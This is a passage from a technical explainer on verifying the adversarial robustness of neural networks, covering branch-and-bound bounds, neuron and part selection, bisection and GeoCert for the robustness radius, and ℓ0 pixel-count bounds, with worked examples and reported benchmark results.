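which is −0.2 at (0.4, 0.4). In the inactive part the first neuron outputs 0, and the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.5x1 + 0.5x2. The lowest value of this is 0.2, at (0.4, −0.4), so the program discards the inactive part.

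Splitting the remaining part on the second neuron fixes the state of both neurons, so no relaxation is needed. If both neurons are active, the margin is 1 − 2x1. If only the first is active, it is 1 − x1 − x2. The margin is at least 0.2 in both cases.

| Splits so far | Lower bounds of the parts | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| first neuron | −0.2 (active), 0.2 (inactive) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
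| first neuron, then second | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first split left L unchanged, although the search was then one step from the exact answer. The number of open parts also stayed at one, so the progress was not visible in either number. The split had halved the area still in question and raised the bound everywhere along the right-hand edge except at the corner (0.4, 0.4). Because L is a minimum, that one point was enough to keep it from rising.

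The lower bound on the radius behaves the same way. For a general ε, L is 1 − 3ε before any split, still 1 − 3ε after the first, and 1 − 2ε after the second. The distance the program can prove safe therefore stays at 1/3 after the first split and rises to 0.5, the exact radius, after the second. So a flat lower bound is weak evidence that a run will fail.

L changes differently on the same problem when the input is split instead. Cutting x1 at 0 gives triangle bounds of 0.467 on the left and −0.067 on the right. Cutting the right half again at x1 = 0.2 gives 0.28 and 0.04. L therefore rises at every step, from −0.2 to −0.067 to 0.04, and two splits again prove robustness at 0.4. Further cuts of x1 bring L closer to 0.2 but never reach it.

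### Getting the split into the bound

Bound propagation doesn't automatically benefit from a neuron split. It bounds each neuron independently, so it can't pass on the fact that z ≥ 0 in one part and z ≤ 0 in the other (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*).

In the network with one input, the margin is 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 0.3x for x between −1 and 1, with a minimum of 0.1 at x = 0. Splitting the neuron that computes ReLU(x) gives an active part, where the margin is 0.1 + 0.7x, and an inactive part, where it is 0.1 − 0.3x. If the program mistakenly minimises each expression over the whole range from −1 to 1, it gets −0.6 for the active part and −0.2 for the inactive part. Both are valid lower bounds, but the overall bound is the smaller one, −0.6, which is worse than the −0.1 that Fast-Lin's slope gave without a split.

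Here one could shorten the range of x, because the neuron's input is x itself. Usually a neuron's input is a combination of many network inputs, and the condition z ≥ 0 cuts through the ball at an angle.

β-CROWN, a method from 2021, uses a Lagrange multiplier instead. In the active part it subtracts βx from the margin, for some β ≥ 0. Since x is at least 0 in that part, the subtraction can only lower the expression, and the result is still a valid lower bound:

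0.1 + (0.7 − β)x ≥ 0.1 − |0.7 − β|.

The bound is −0.6 at β = 0, −0.25 at β = 0.35, and 0.1 at β = 0.7. In the inactive part, where x is at most 0, the method adds βx, and β = 0.3 again gives 0.1, so the bound is now exact in both parts. The optimiser adjusts these multipliers together with the slopes of α-CROWN. As before, it can stop at any point, because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound.

The network with two inputs did not need any of this, because the lowest point of the bound in each of its parts happened to satisfy the condition.

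### The same search inside a general solver

One can also hand the whole problem to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a switch a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. With z for the neuron's input, y for its output, and l and u for the ends of the range of z, the constraints are

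y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The inequalities force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the last two inequalities gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the triangle relaxation.

The solver then runs its own branch and bound. It relaxes the switches, solves the linear program, picks a switch with a fractional value, and splits the problem into the cases a = 0 and a = 1, which is a neuron split. In solver terms, U is the value of the "incumbent", the best feasible solution found so far, and L is the "best bound". Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake helped to establish this approach in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019).

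An interrupted solver therefore gives anytime bounds on the margin, and changing its objective gives anytime bounds on the radius. If the solver minimises the distance ‖x − x0‖ subject to the margin being zero or less, every incumbent is an adversarial example, so its distance is an upper bound on the radius, and the solver's best bound is a lower bound. This formulation needs neuron ranges that hold over the whole region the solver searches, and a larger region makes them looser.

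According to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024), the approach requires too much computation to be practical for large networks. Specialised verifiers keep the search but replace the linear programs with bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many similar calculations at once. De Palma and colleagues bounded several hundred problems at a time on one GPU and reduced average verification times by factors of up to 50 compared with earlier complete verifiers.

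### When only the sign matters

Most verifiers just have to say whether the ball around an input is safe, so they don't wait for L to meet U. They discard a part as soon as its lower bound is above zero, even if U is much higher. They stop when no open parts are left, which proves robustness, or when some input has a margin of zero or less. (De Palma and colleagues print the second condition as the incumbent becoming "positive", where it should be negative.)

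This saves a lot of splitting, but it makes the final margin bound hard to interpret. In the example network, a verifier that splits inputs would stop at a bound of 0.04, while the true smallest margin is 0.2. Another verifier might stop at 0.2 because it happened to split neurons. Differences in these bounds between networks therefore depend more on where each search ended than on the networks themselves.

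The lower bound on the radius is unaffected, because it depends only on the sign. The upper bound can be looser, because the first adversarial example a verifier finds may be close to the edge of the ball. As with examples found by an attack, it is worth moving this one back towards the original input before recording its distance.

If the run times out, the open parts all have lower bounds of zero or less, so the run doesn't determine whether the network is robust at that ε. The program could still report L and U, which take no extra work to keep, but a program that reports only "unknown" discards them.

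### Choosing which neuron to split

The choice of neuron strongly affects the number of parts. Strong branching, which tries every possible split and keeps the best one, usually gives small search trees but takes far too long. Lu and Kumar trained a second neural network to imitate its choices. On convolutional networks, this roughly halved both the number of branches and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule of the time. De Palma and colleagues reached similar performance without the training. Their rule, FSB, finds promising neurons with a score that is quick to compute, then computes fast bounds to choose among them.

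Li and colleagues instead find the input where the relaxed margin is lowest and split the neuron whose relaxation contributes the most error there. In their example, two neurons have equal weight. The first has the range −2 to 18 and input 8 at that point, so its upper line is at 9, an error of 1. The second has the range −4 to 4 and input 0, so its upper line is at 2, an error of 2. Their rule therefore splits the second neuron, whereas a rule based on the width of the range would split the first.

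In the two-input example network, their rule starts from (0.4, −0.4). There, the first neuron's line is 0.4 too high and the second's is exact, so the rule splits the first neuron. In the active part, the lowest point is (0.4, 0.4), where the second neuron's line is 0.4 too high. The rule picks the right neuron each time, but L still does not improve after the first split.

Li and colleagues added the rule to α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR, a standard score that also needs no trial splits. On a deep network for CIFAR-10 images, the mean number of branches fell from 1,699 with BaBSR to 8 with the rule. The mean time fell only from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds, since most of these problems needed little or no splitting. On a wider network, the median fell from 5 branches to 4, but the mean rose from 33,533 to 52,884 because a few problems became much harder. FSB's mean on that network was 19,768,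 lower than both.

The score multiplies each neuron's error by its coefficient in the relaxation. When Li and colleagues used the real network's gradient instead, the mean number of branches on the deep network rose from 8 to more than 300,000. The real gradient is zero for a neuron that is inactive at the chosen input, so that neuron gets a score of zero however much it loosens the bound. Their results count proofs and counterexamples together, but a rule that targets relaxation error should mainly help proofs.

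### Choosing which part to work on next

Zhou and colleagues point out that in the standard search, where parts share no information, the order in which parts are searched hardly affects how long a proof takes, because a proof has to settle every part. Order matters more when there is a counterexample, because the search can stop as soon as it finds one.

Two verifiers from 2025 take advantage of this. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABONN, which scores each open part by how likely it is to contain a counterexample. The score rises with the number of splits so far, because a negative bound is less likely to be due to the relaxation when less of the part is relaxed. It also rises as the lower bound gets more negative, and by default the two factors have equal weight. To avoid relying too much on the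 score, ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, which gives a bonus to branches it has rarely visited.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, which uses the same score in two ways. One version always follows the more suspicious branch. The other picks some branches at random, often at first and less often as the run goes on.

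With 1,000 seconds per problem, ABONN solved 397 of 552 problems. A plain search, which is the same program visiting parts in the order it created them, solved 230, and α,β-CROWN solved 249. The greedy version of Oliva solved 539 of 690, compared with 276 for the plain search and 307 for α,β-CROWN. The gains came from the CIFAR-10 networks. On the two digit-recognition networks, ABONN solved slightly fewer problems than the plain search. The comparison with the plain search is fairer than the one with α,β-CROWN, which gets much of its speed from GPUs, because both papers list only an eight-core processor as hardware.

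As expected, the improvement is mostly in finding counterexamples. On problems that ended in a proof, Oliva took about as long as the plain search. ABONN was also faster at proofs on one of the two networks for which Fukuda and colleagues break down the times. This surprised them, and they suspect that the new order led to better splits by the neuron-selection rule.

The order in which a program works on the parts affects an anytime bound, even if the run will end in a proof. L is the lowest bound among the open parts, so it can rise only when the program works on the part with that bound. A program that always picks this part raises L as early as its splits allow. Depth-first search, which Zhou and colleagues say is slightly preferred in verifiers because it uses memory efficiently, can leave this part untouched until the end, so L doesn't rise until then. If the two programs were interrupted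 at the same moment, they could return very different intervals, although they would need the same total time to finish.

### Skipping intermediate bounds

Ren and colleagues save time on proofs by computing fewer bounds. Along a branch of the search tree, the lower bound usually starts negative, rises with each split, and eventually becomes positive. The standard search computes it after every split. Their verifier, BMiner, makes several splits at once and computes the bound only at the end.

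One version doubles the size of its jumps until the bound is positive, then uses binary search to find the depth where the sign changed. A faster version extrapolates from earlier bounds. If the bound was −10 at the start and −6 after four splits, it has risen by 1 per split, so the program tries a depth of ten next. The guess can be poor when the bound rises unevenly. In the example network, the bound on the active branch stays at −0.2, so a straight line through the two values never reaches zero.

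The extrapolating version reduced average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network, though results ranged from 16.7% slower to 44.7% faster. The doubling version saved only about 4%. Ren and colleagues also count proofs and counterexamples separately, which few papers do. Their totals over the 500 problems, again with 1,000 seconds each and using only CPU cores, are as follows.

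| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner, doubling | 366 | 8 |
| BMiner, extrapolating | 373 | 12 |

Oliva found more than three times as many counterexamples as any of the other verifiers, but also proved the fewest problems robust. It solved fewer problems overall than α,β-CROWN, although it had solved more in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments. The two sets contain different problems, and a set with more counterexamples to find would favour Oliva. Someone who needs both a lower and an upper bound on the radius has reason to run two verifiers, one to look for adversarial examples and the other to prove that there are none.

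### Reusing what the search has already proved

In the standard search, a proof for one part does nothing for the others. Zhou and colleagues turn each proof into a cut, an extra inequality that tightens the relaxation without excluding any possible counterexample. Suppose the program has proved the part where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so the switches satisfy

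a1 + a3 ≥ 1.

This cut is useless if added unchanged to the tree it came from. If the search split neuron 1 first, then a1 = 1 throughout the active side, so the inequality already holds there. The same happens in the example network, where the proof for the inactive part after the first split gives a1 ≥ 1, which the active part already satisfies.

The BICCOS method therefore tries to strengthen each cut by dropping the neurons that contributed least to the proof and computing the bound again. If neuron 3 alone is enough, the cut becomes a3 ≥ 1 and applies on both sides of the split on neuron 1. BICCOS also begins with several short searches that split different neurons, shares cuts among them, and then continues only one search. It works through the tree level by level, because parts near the top depend on fewer neurons and give stronger cuts.

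BICCOS speeds up proofs. On the CIFAR-100 problems from the 2024 competition, it raised the number of proofs from 119 to 125, out of at most 168 possible. On the TinyImageNet problems, it raised the number from 135 to 140, out of at most 157. For one CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks, it proved robustness for 54.5% of the images instead of 47.5%, with an upper limit of 65%. An earlier method took its cuts from a mixed-integer solver. Those cuts helped on small networks, but on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, which have 14 to 32 million parameters, they produced no more proofs than using no cuts.

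With a cut in place, a part's lower bound covers only the inputs that the cut allows, and the smallest margin may be at an input that the cut excludes. This is harmless if the program only has to determine the sign of the smallest margin, since it has already proved that the margin is positive at the excluded inputs. A program that reports L as a bound on the smallest margin has to include the bounds from the proved parts in its minimum.

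### Tighter relaxations before the first split

A tighter relaxation can also reduce the number of splits. The inequalities that Shmuel and Katz add to Marabou each involve two or three neurons. Marabou uses them only once, before splitting, and then goes back to the faster DeepPoly bounds because repeating the calculation for every part would take too long.

Most of the gain in solved queries came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons. Given just under four hours per query, Marabou solved 98 of 100 queries on this network with the inequalities and 33 without them. Many easier queries became slower because the extra calculation took longer than the splitting it saved. Shmuel and Katz count proofs and counterexamples together, so the results don't show how much each improved. The inequalities only tighten bounds, which helps proofs directly and can help a search for counterexamples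 by ruling out parts of the search space that contain none.

Marabou usually solved fewer queries when it applied the inequalities to groups of neurons throughout the network. It solved 94 of 344 queries this way, compared with 202 without the inequalities. On the eight-layer network, this version solved none. On one small network with multiplication and softmax operations, however, it solved all 36 queries, while the selective version solved 29 and the original Marabou solved 10.

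## Narrowing an interval for the robustness radius

Most verifiers check whether an adversarial example lies within one given distance of the original input. A program can narrow an interval for the radius by running the verifier at a series of distances, usually chosen by bisection, which tries the middle of the current interval each time. GeoCert instead grows a ball around the original input until the ball touches an adversarial example.

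### Bisection

The program needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u to start with. If the network classifies the original input correctly, l can be 0, and an attack can supply u. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Run the verifier at ε = (l + u)/2.
2. If the verifier proves robustness, raise l to ε.
3. If it finds an adversarial example, lower u to the distance of that example, which may be less than ε.
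4. If it times out, leave both bounds alone and choose another distance.
5. Stop when u − l is small enough or the total time runs out.

Each definite answer at least halves the interval. An interval that starts 0.8 wide is at most 0.0016 wide after nine answers and at most 0.0008 wide after ten, so reaching a precision of 0.001 takes at most ten answered queries.

In the example network, the original input is (0, 0) and distance is measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The attack found (0.8, 0), so the interval initially runs from 0 to 0.8. The first four queries could go as follows.

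| ε | Result | l | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | proof | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | adversarial example (0.55, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 0.475 | proof | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| 0.5125 | adversarial example (0.5125, 0.1) | 0.475 | 0.5125 |

The width is now 0.0375. It would have been 0.05 if the program had lowered u only to 0.6 after the second query, instead of to the example's actual distance. Moving that example towards the origin would have narrowed the interval even more, because the line between them crosses the decision boundary at a distance of 0.5, the true radius.

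Without an attack, the program can look for an upper end by doubling the distance until a proof fails. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) does this starting at 0.01, then bisects between the last distance it proved and the one where the proof failed. If the radius is 0.5 and the verifier always finishes, the doubling takes seven queries and gives an interval from 0.32 to 0.64.

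The number of queries is a poor guide to the running time, because bisection converges on the distances where verification is slowest. Just below the radius, even a slightly loose relaxation fails to prove robustness, and just above it, the adversarial examples may fill only a tiny part of the ball. In the example network, the triangle relaxation proves robustness at 0.3 without splitting, but at 0.475 the verifier has to split both neurons.

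Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, ran 798 queries on three fairly small digit-recognition networks, with a one-hour limit per query. Of these, 474 timed out, many in the range where the answer changes from robust to not robust. The share of timeouts is higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers placed extra queries in this range and used a general-purpose solver that doesn't run attacks.

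For the same reason, a better starting interval reduces the total time by a smaller fraction than it reduces the number of queries. Starting the example from the relaxation's lower bound of 1/3 and the improved attack's upper bound of 0.5 reduces the maximum from ten queries to eight, but the queries saved are mostly easy ones.

### When the middle query times out

Rerunning the query with the same time limit will probably give another timeout. The program can instead try a radius closer to one end of the interval, where an answer is usually easier to get. A ball slightly larger than one already proved safe should have a comfortable margin, and a ball near the upper end has more room for adversarial examples.

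When a query times out, Elsaleh and colleagues' program tries points closer to the ends of the interval, alternating between the lower and upper end. Suppose the interval is 0.4 to 0.6 and the query at 0.5 times out. The program next tries 0.45. If the queries keep timing out, it tries 0.55, then 0.425, then 0.575, halving its distance from the ends after each pair. After any definite answer, it returns to the middle of the new interval. For example, a proof at 0.45 narrows the interval to 0.45 to 0.6, so the next query is at 0.525.

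When these queries succeed as expected, they remove less of the interval than a query at the midpoint would. The proof at 0.45 removes a quarter of the width, while a proof at 0.5 would have removed half.

Another option is to give the query more time. In a separate experiment, on a controller for docking spacecraft, Elsaleh and colleagues allowed 5 seconds for the first attempt. After each timeout, they cut the input region in half and allowed each half 1.5 times as long, repeating this up to a total of 1,200 seconds. Cutting the region suits a system with four inputs, but for an image it makes more sense to extend only the time limit.

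With several processors, the program doesn't have to depend on a single query. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, use k-binary search, which runs queries at k distances in parallel. With k = 3 and an interval from 0.4 to 0.8, it would try 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the query at 0.6 finishes first, the program stops whichever query is no longer needed, which is the one at 0.5 after a proof of robustness or the one at 0.7 after an adversarial example.

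Three queries run in parallel divide the interval into four if all are answered, so narrowing its width from 0.8 to 0.001 takes five rounds instead of the ten needed with one query per round. The five rounds can use up to fifteen queries, so this saves waiting time but not necessarily computation. Even so, Bosman, Berger and colleagues found complete verification too slow to give dependable radii for some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs.

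### Counting a timeout as an answer

Treating every timeout as "unsafe", or every timeout as "safe", simplifies the bisection but can produce a narrow interval that doesn't contain the radius.

The example network has a true radius of 0.5 and bounds of 0.4 and 0.5125. If a query at 0.45 times out and the program counts this as unsafe, it lowers u to 0.45, although no adversarial example is that close. All later queries fall between 0.4 and 0.45, where the correct answer is always "robust". The program ends with an interval such as 0.449 to 0.45, which excludes the true radius. The lower bound is still valid, because only proofs have raised it.

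Counting a timeout as safe is worse. If the bounds are 0.4 and 0.7 and the query at 0.55 times out, the program raises l to 0.55 and reports a guarantee for a ball that contains the adversarial example (0.5, 0). Later queries only test radii above 0.55, so they will never correct the mistake.

Incomplete verifiers cause the "unsafe" error even without a timeout, because they can fail to prove a true statement. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes such a search with Fast-Lin, where a failed proof lowers the upper end of the interval. With the triangle relaxation on the example network, proofs succeed at 0.2 and 0.3 and fail at 0.35 and 0.4, so the search converges to 1/3. The upper end of this interval bounds the largest radius that the relaxation can prove, but it does not bound the robustness radius itself.

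*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) calls the robustness radius found by bisection "exact" when the verifier is complete and "approximate" when it is incomplete. The transformer verifier above avoids the problem by returning only the largest distance it proved safe.

A program that computes both bounds should therefore store three numbers: the largest distance at which robustness was proved, the distance of the nearest adversarial example found, and the smallest distance at which a proof failed. Only the first two are bounds on the radius, but the third helps in choosing the next query.

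### Reusing work from earlier queries

The queries in a bisection concern the same network and the same input, so starting each one from scratch wastes work. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that the verifier has ruled out for any adversarial example within the queried distance. A conflict found at one distance also holds at every smaller distance, because every input within the smaller distance is also within the larger one.

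In the example network at ε = 0.6, no adversarial example has both neurons inactive, because the margin is 1 when both are inactive. The verifier can reuse this fact in a later query at ε = 0.475. In the branch where the first neuron is inactive, it can mark the second as active without computing a bound.

A conflict found at one distance may not hold at a larger one. At 0.475 all four combinations are conflicts, since the whole ball is safe. If the program reused them at 0.6, it would rule out every combination and wrongly conclude that the network is robust, despite the adversarial example at (0.55, 0.2). Each query therefore reuses conflicts only from earlier queries at larger distances. In a bisection, those are queries that found an adversarial example or timed out, because after a proof the program never tries a smaller distance. A timed-out query can still speed up later ones, even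 though it changes neither bound.

Elsaleh and colleagues added a SAT solver, a program for problems of pure logic, to the Marabou verifier to apply the conflicts. At each part of the search, Marabou first propagates bounds as usual, then passes the neuron states fixed so far to the SAT solver. If these states contradict a known conflict, Marabou discards that part of the search. If they leave only one possible state for another neuron, Marabou fixes that neuron too.

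In the experiment on 1,000 digit images mentioned earlier, this method raised the number of radii found from 160 to 185, leaving 815 unfinished. The network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

| | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time (seconds) | 315.6 | 233.5 |
| Conflicts recorded per image | – | 107.4 |
| Times a conflict helped, per image | – | 8.2 |

Reusing conflicts cut the mean time by 26%, although most conflicts were never useful. One likely reason is that Elsaleh and colleagues record every neuron state on the branch, including those the proof didn't need, and a longer conflict applies to fewer parts. They leave shortening the conflicts to future work.

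Elsaleh and colleagues don't give the time limit for this experiment or say which images the mean times cover. The limit must have been at least 315.6 seconds per image, because that was the mean time without reuse. If the 815 unfinished images were counted at the full limit, they alone would bring the mean with reuse above 257 seconds. The reported mean is 233.5 seconds, so it must exclude at least some of them, and the 26% saving may not apply to the harder images.

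A program can also reuse the search tree. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* saves the parts at the ends of the branches and starts the next query from them. This is sound whether the region grows or shrinks, because the parts still cover every combination of neuron states. The program only has to recompute their bounds. But if the new query is much easier, the program starts with more parts than it needs.

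Bosman, Liu and colleagues pass both the search tree and the solver's cuts from one query to the next. The saved work stays valid when the distance shrinks, though it may be looser than necessary. If the distance grows, some cuts and bounds may fail, and the solver may have to reopen parts of the tree it had discarded. Using the saved work, the solver finished all 170 queries that had timed out after an hour and for which the query at the nearest solved distance had ended in a proof. This took about 15 minutes on average for one network and 6 minutes for another.

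Reuse between two distances with adversarial examples slowed down 116 of 120 queries and raised the mean time from 142 to 731 seconds. Bosman, Liu and colleagues caution that their solver, SYMPHONY, is not a state-of-the-art baseline, so a faster verifier may gain much less. The 170 queries that timed out also had no earlier answers to compare with. Anyone using this method on a growing ball should check that the solver has dropped the invalid bounds.

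### Growing a ball through the linear regions

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, which computes the radius in a single search. GeoCert moves through the network's linear regions, whose flat sides are called facets. Most facets are where a neuron switches between active and inactive. The rest are where the margin reaches zero, and they make up the decision boundary.

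1. Start with the region that contains the original input, and compute the distance from the input to each of its facets.
2. Put the facets in a list ordered by distance.
3. Take the nearest facet from the list. If it is on the decision boundary, stop: its distance is the exact radius.
4. Otherwise, open the region on the other side, add its facets to the list, and return to step 3.

The distance to the nearest facet in the list is always a lower bound on the radius. A straight line from the original input to any unexplored point must cross a facet in the list, so no unexplored point is closer than the nearest facet. The list also includes the decision-boundary facets of the explored regions. Jordan and colleagues prove that the distances at which facets leave the list never decrease, so the lower bound never gets worse. Whenever the program adds a decision-boundary facet, the nearest point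 on it is an adversarial example with margin zero, so the distance to that point is an upper bound on the radius.

In the example network, all four regions meet at (0, 0), so the first facets would be at distance 0. Moving the original input to (−0.2, 0) shows the method better. Both neurons are inactive there, the margin is 1, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.6. The table shows the bounds after the program opens each region and drops the facets with explored regions on both sides.

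| Region opened | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| neither neuron active | 0.1 | none |
| only the first active | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| only the second active | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| both active | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The upper bound is exact after two regions, but the program has to open all four to prove it.

Jordan and colleagues speed this up with a Lipschitz bound L, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin at the original input is m, it can't reach zero within a distance of m/L, so m/L is a lower bound on the radius before the search has opened any regions. In the example, m is 1 and L is 2, so this lower bound is 0.5. On a real network, the program computes L with Fast-Lip, a method by Weng and colleagues that takes about as much computation as running the network eight times.

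The same bound also improves the order of the search. GeoCert can rank facets by the smallest value of distance plus margin/L on the facet, instead of by distance alone. A point with a large margin must be far from the decision boundary, so the search can postpone it. On the boundary the margin is zero and the value equals the distance, so the search still ends at the exact radius. In the example, the first two facets are at distance 0.1 with margin 1, so both get the value 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The lower bound is therefore 0.6 after one region and meets the upper bound after two.

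On trained networks the saving varied. Over 50 images, the average number of regions fell from 5.1 to 4.2 on a network with 70 hidden neurons that only had to tell 1s from 7s, and from 90.3 to 27.5 on a network with 40 hidden neurons that had to recognise all ten digits. These counts are far below the worst case, but each region can require solving a separate optimisation problem for every neuron. An upper bound from an attack reduces this work because the program can skip any facet outside the ball of that radius.

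The method is exact for ReLU networks and distances such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ if it runs to the end. Jordan and colleagues compared it with a mixed-integer solver on 1,000 images of 1s and 7s. The table gives the average bound and the average time in seconds.

| Network and distance | Fast-Lip | GeoCert | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 neurons, ℓ∞ | 0.092 in 0.012 | 0.175 in 1.453 | 0.175 in 0.771 |
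| 40 neurons, ℓ∞ | 0.116 in 0.009 | 0.190 in 4.924 | 0.190 in 0.797 |
| 70 neurons, ℓ2 | 0.905 in 0.007 | 1.414 in 2.816 | 1.414 in 1.972 |
| 40 neurons, ℓ2 | 1.124 in 0.008 | 1.533 in 6.958 | 1.533 in 4.466 |

GeoCert and the solver both found the exact radius, and the solver was faster every time. Fast-Lip's starting bound was between 53% and 73% of the exact radius and took about a hundredth of a second to compute.

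Jordan and colleagues then tried a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, where neither exact method finished in five minutes. On the five images they list, GeoCert's lower bounds were 2.251, 1.356, 1.620, 2.499 and 2.402, while the solver's were 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2. The solver's bounds are round numbers because it was run only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have proved a bound of 2.3. Even Fast-Lip gave a higher bound on two of the images. Starting the solver from Fast-Lip's bound and bisecting would have made the comparison fairer. In the five minutes, GeoCert improved on Fast-Lip's bounds by 3% to 28%.

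### What is left after an interruption

If bisection stops during a query, it returns the interval from the last definite answer. In the example network, a program interrupted during its third query, at 0.475, returns 0.4 to 0.55 whether that query had been running for a second or an hour. This can waste a lot of computing time because the last queries tend to be the slowest. Saved conflicts make a later restart faster, but they don't narrow the current interval.

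GeoCert loses almost nothing when it stops early, because its current lower bound already reflects every region it has explored. Its upper bound is less dependable, because until the search reaches a region that touches the decision boundary, the only upper bound comes from an attack and can be loose. The ℓ2 distances that GeoCert found were on average 31.6% shorter than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard choice at the time. Bisection is less affected by this problem, because any query above the radius can return a closer adversarial example.

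The choice between bisection and minimising the distance directly usually depends on the size of the network. Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks with at most 70 hidden neurons and left larger ones to future work, while the network in Elsaleh and colleagues' experiment has 512. Bisection also works with any verifier, so it can use faster ones as they appear. Bosman, Berger and colleagues chose it over direct solvers for this flexibility.

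## Bounding the number of pixels or features that can change safely

Bisection and GeoCert narrow an interval of real numbers. If distance means the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 distance), the radius is a whole number, and a program can check every single pixel, then every pair, then every triple. But the number of cases grows quickly. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, about 307,000 pairs and about 80 million triples.

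Because the number of changed pixels is a whole number, bounds that differ by 1 determine the radius exactly. If every change to two pixels is safe and some change to three pixels is not, the lower bound is 2, the upper bound is 3, and the radius is 3.

Ruan and colleagues suggest that the ℓ0 distance is a good proxy for physical attacks that alter a small part of an object, such as a sticker on a street sign. But a sticker usually covers far more than the handful of pixels for which anyone can currently prove safety, so the proofs give little protection against stickers. They do rule out attacks on a few isolated pixels, which people barely notice. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly all of 349 participants still recognised images with up to 44 of 784 pixels (5.61%) changed.

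### Trying every set of pixels

L0-TRE is the program that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2018 and renamed DeepTRE in the 2019 conference version. It computes both bounds from the same trial inputs, starting with t = 1:

1. List every set of t pixels.
2. For each set, try every combination of a few grid values for those pixels and leave the rest of the image alone. A grid spacing of 0.25 gives four values per pixel.
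3. For each set, keep the combination that most reduces the network's confidence in the original class. Rank the sets by the size of this reduction.
4. Check the class of the top-ranked input. If it is still the original class, raise the lower bound to t. If not, the input is an adversarial example with t changed pixels, so the radius is t and the search ends.
5. To get an upper bound, apply the changes from the top-ranked set, then add those from the second set, the third, and so on until the class changes.
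6. Restore every changed pixel that the misclassification doesn't need. The number of pixels still changed is the upper bound.
7. Increase t by one and start again.

The lower bound is proven only if neither the grid nor the ranking can miss an adversarial example. The upper bound doesn't depend on this, because it comes with a misclassified image.

A made-up network with six pixels shows how the rounds work. All six pixels start at 0 and can rise to 1, there are two classes, and the margin is

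m(x) = 1 − 0.5·max(x1, x2) − 0.4·x3 − 0.3·x4 − 1.1·min(x5, x6).

With two classes, the confidence falls whenever the margin falls, so ranking changes by either gives the same order. Suppose the grid includes the value 1. At t = 1, raising pixel 1 or pixel 2 lowers the margin by 0.5, pixel 3 by 0.4, and pixel 4 by 0.3. Pixels 5 and 6 have no effect on their own. The top-ranked change leaves a margin of 0.5, so the lower bound rises to 1. The program then accumulates changes to get an upper bound.

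| Changed pixels | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −0.2 |
| 1, 3, 4 (pixel 2 restored) | −0.2 |

Changing four pixels causes a misclassification, but one of the changes is redundant, so the upper bound is 3. In the second round, the program tries all 15 pairs and finds that changing pixels 5 and 6 together gives a margin of −0.1, so the radius is 2. The first round missed this pair because it ranked pixels individually, and these two matter only together.

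Each round takes 4ᵗ network evaluations per set. The table gives the total per round for full-size digit images and for digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels.

| t | Sets of t among 784 pixels | Evaluations, 784 pixels | Evaluations, 196 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 3,136 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 4.9 million | 305,760 |
| 3 | 80,007,984 | 5.1 billion | 79 million |

A fourth round on the full-size image would take about 4 trillion evaluations. Ruan and colleagues run the trial inputs through the network in large batches on a GPU, which made the program 38 times faster on handwritten digits and 93 times faster on CIFAR-10. They count each batch as a single query, so their query counts don't show how fast the number of evaluations grows.

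### How quickly the intervals closed

The main experiment used 5,300 of the reduced digit images and three rounds. The first round took less than 0.1 seconds per image, and the centres of its intervals averaged 1.97 pixels, within 7% of the final average of 2.1.

Individual estimates can be far off even when the average is this accurate. For the worst image, the interval after the first round was 1 to 27. If the uncertainty of 1 reported after the second round is again the full gap, the new interval was 2 to 3 and the radius was exactly 3. In that case, the first estimate of 14, the centre of the first interval, was 11 pixels too high.

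Ruan and colleagues ran only two rounds on a larger network with tens of thousands of hidden neurons, using 2,400 full-size images. They report tight estimates for most of the images. Two rounds can't raise the lower bound above 2, so they can determine the radius only for images where it is 3 or less.

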